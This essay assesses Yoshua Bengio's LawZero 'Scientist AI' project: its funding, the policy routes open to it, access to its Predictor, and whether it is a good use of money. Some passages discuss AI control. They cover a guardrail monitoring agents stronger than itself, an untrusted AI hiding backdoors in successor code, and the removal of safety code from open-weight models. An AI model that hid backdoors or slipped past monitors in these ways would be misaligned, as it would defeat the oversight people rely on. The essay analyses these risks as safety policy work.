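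Mandatory audits or licences could let a company use either Scientist AI or another method that it shows works as well. That seems better than a law requiring Scientist AI, which nobody has demonstrated. If Canada and Germany passed such a law, they would also be forcing companies to use a product the two governments had funded.

Bengio argues that a working example would make regulation easier, because governments would no longer fear that safety rules would leave their companies behind. Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight in September, while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

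France has sought agreement on safety from AI companies. After talks with about 50 participants, President Emmanuel Macron said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. On 9 November his office published *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes building safe AI as a "common responsibility". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the statement lacked effective enforcement. LawZero also wants more than a shutdown mechanism, which may stop an agent only after the harm has started.

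Governments could instead make companies liable for the damage their agents cause, which Bengio mentions as a way to make safety profitable. Insurers might then charge less for agents with an effective guardrail. This could work for common losses such as misdirected payments, because insurers could tell from claims whether the guardrail helped. It would work less well for catastrophes, because there would be no past claims and the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay.

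### A public system run by allied states

Bengio also suggested that a coalition of countries could fund advanced AI and control it jointly. Its members would agree to develop AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin thought that countries such as Canada, the UK and Australia would struggle to beat the largest companies with the same approach, but might have a chance with a different one. Bengio added that safety technology would give these countries something to bargain with.

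Wiblin objected that 10 or 20 governments could work together to oppress everyone else, or that one of them could seize control. Bengio answered that the group should begin with democracies and a clear treaty, and admit other countries later. He hopes that if ten governments share power, one bad member could not take over.

LawZero's two government funders could be the start of such a coalition. When LawZero launched, Booth reported that Bengio wanted to involve governments in running it. A public system could offer people a safer alternative to commercial agents, but it could not block actions by an American or Chinese company's agents unless the people running those agents connected it to them.

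### The appeal to company staff

Bengio is also trying to recruit from the companies. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that safety teams inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not believe sufficient regulation would come in time, even though the companies were asking for it. He added that LawZero had "a plan to secure billions more", but that it and similar groups lacked time and people.

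Bengio acknowledged that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. Staying could also help LawZero, which needs people inside the companies who understand its guardrail and will argue for adopting it. The people most likely to do so are the ones he is asking to leave. The letter makes more sense if he now expects governments rather than companies to pay for the full-scale system. In April he still hoped that a small demonstration would persuade companies to fund it.

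Bengio has a stake in this advice, because LawZero would benefit from hiring these people. But a few dozen experienced engineers would make a much larger difference to an organization of LawZero's size than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who should have access to the Predictor?

An honest predictor that can recognise a recipe for a toxin can also help someone improve one. The Predictor is not trained to refuse, so anyone with a copy could run it without the code that withholds dangerous answers.

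In an April 2025 talk, Bengio warned about this problem with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can delete the lines of code that impose safety conditions, or train the safety behaviour out of the model. He also saw advantages in such models, which speed up safety research, including his own group's, and spread power more widely. His argument implies that publicly releasing a capable Predictor would probably be too dangerous. Keeping it on LawZero's computers would be safer, but then LawZero and its funders would decide who could use it.

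LawZero does not appear to have published an access policy. In its March 2026 account, it only suggests limits on what users of a public version could ask. A policy would need to state who may hold a copy, who may change the list of harms, and whether governments that fund LawZero may query the Predictor without the Guardrail. It should also let outside researchers examine the Predictor closely, because they cannot test LawZero's claims otherwise.

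The Predictor could also speed up AI research. Suppose one in ten proposed improvements to a model works. Researchers who try them at random need an average of ten attempts to find one that works, but only two if the Predictor's top choices work half the time. If Bengio is right that the method improves reasoning, a company could also copy it, add reinforcement learning and build a stronger agent without the safety benefits.

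He would probably reply that companies are automating AI research anyway. He told 80,000 Hours that using an untrusted AI to design its successors was "the most crazy, dangerous bet", because it could hide backdoors in code that people no longer read fully. An honest system could look for those backdoors, which is a good reason to let companies use it to check code, but not a reason to let them use it to choose experiments.

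### Is it the best use of the money?

According to Wiblin, critics worry that Scientist AI would be less sound in practice than on paper. They also worry that it would arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. The same money could instead fund monitoring of the agents people already use, or campaigns to slow AI development.

In the interview, Wiblin gave an argument many safety researchers make for working on existing models. If the current risk of disaster is 50% and fixing the worst problems would cut it to 10%, that work removes 40 percentage points of risk, and even a perfect new method could then remove only the remaining 10. Bengio answered that going from 10% to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, but using that scale doesn't change how many disasters the step would prevent. He argued more convincingly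 that the two approaches don't exclude each other and that LawZero costs a small fraction of what companies spend.

What matters for a funder is how much the next few hundred million dollars would achieve. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Scientist AI works, a 40% chance that it is then ready in time, and a 40% chance that companies then use it:

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048

If success removed the remaining 10 percentage points of risk, the project would reduce the risk by about half a percentage point on average. To do as well, existing methods would have to lower the risk from 10% to about 9.5% with the same money. That could be difficult if they are already well funded, or easy if good projects still need money. All these figures are invented, but they show that a project that will probably fail can still be worth funding, and that a small chance of adoption lowers its value as much as a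 small chance of working.

Bengio doubts that existing methods can keep up. At an event described in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said that "if capabilities continue and we don't solve alignment", some AIs will almost certainly be smart enough to get through our defences. Wiblin is more hopeful. He guesses that the companies' methods are more likely than not to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but he considers that chance of success far too low. Bengio's warning also applies to his own guardrail if it is much weaker than the agents it monitors.

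Slowing development would also help LawZero. In the example, raising the chance of being ready in time from 40% to 80% would double the project's value. Bengio supports both the project and a slowdown, which his October letter calls for. The two could still conflict if governments put off regulation because they expected a technical solution, or if companies used a rough guardrail in 2027 to justify releasing stronger agents sooner. LawZero could make this less likely by publishing, with the first version, a list of the agents that version is too weak to monitor.
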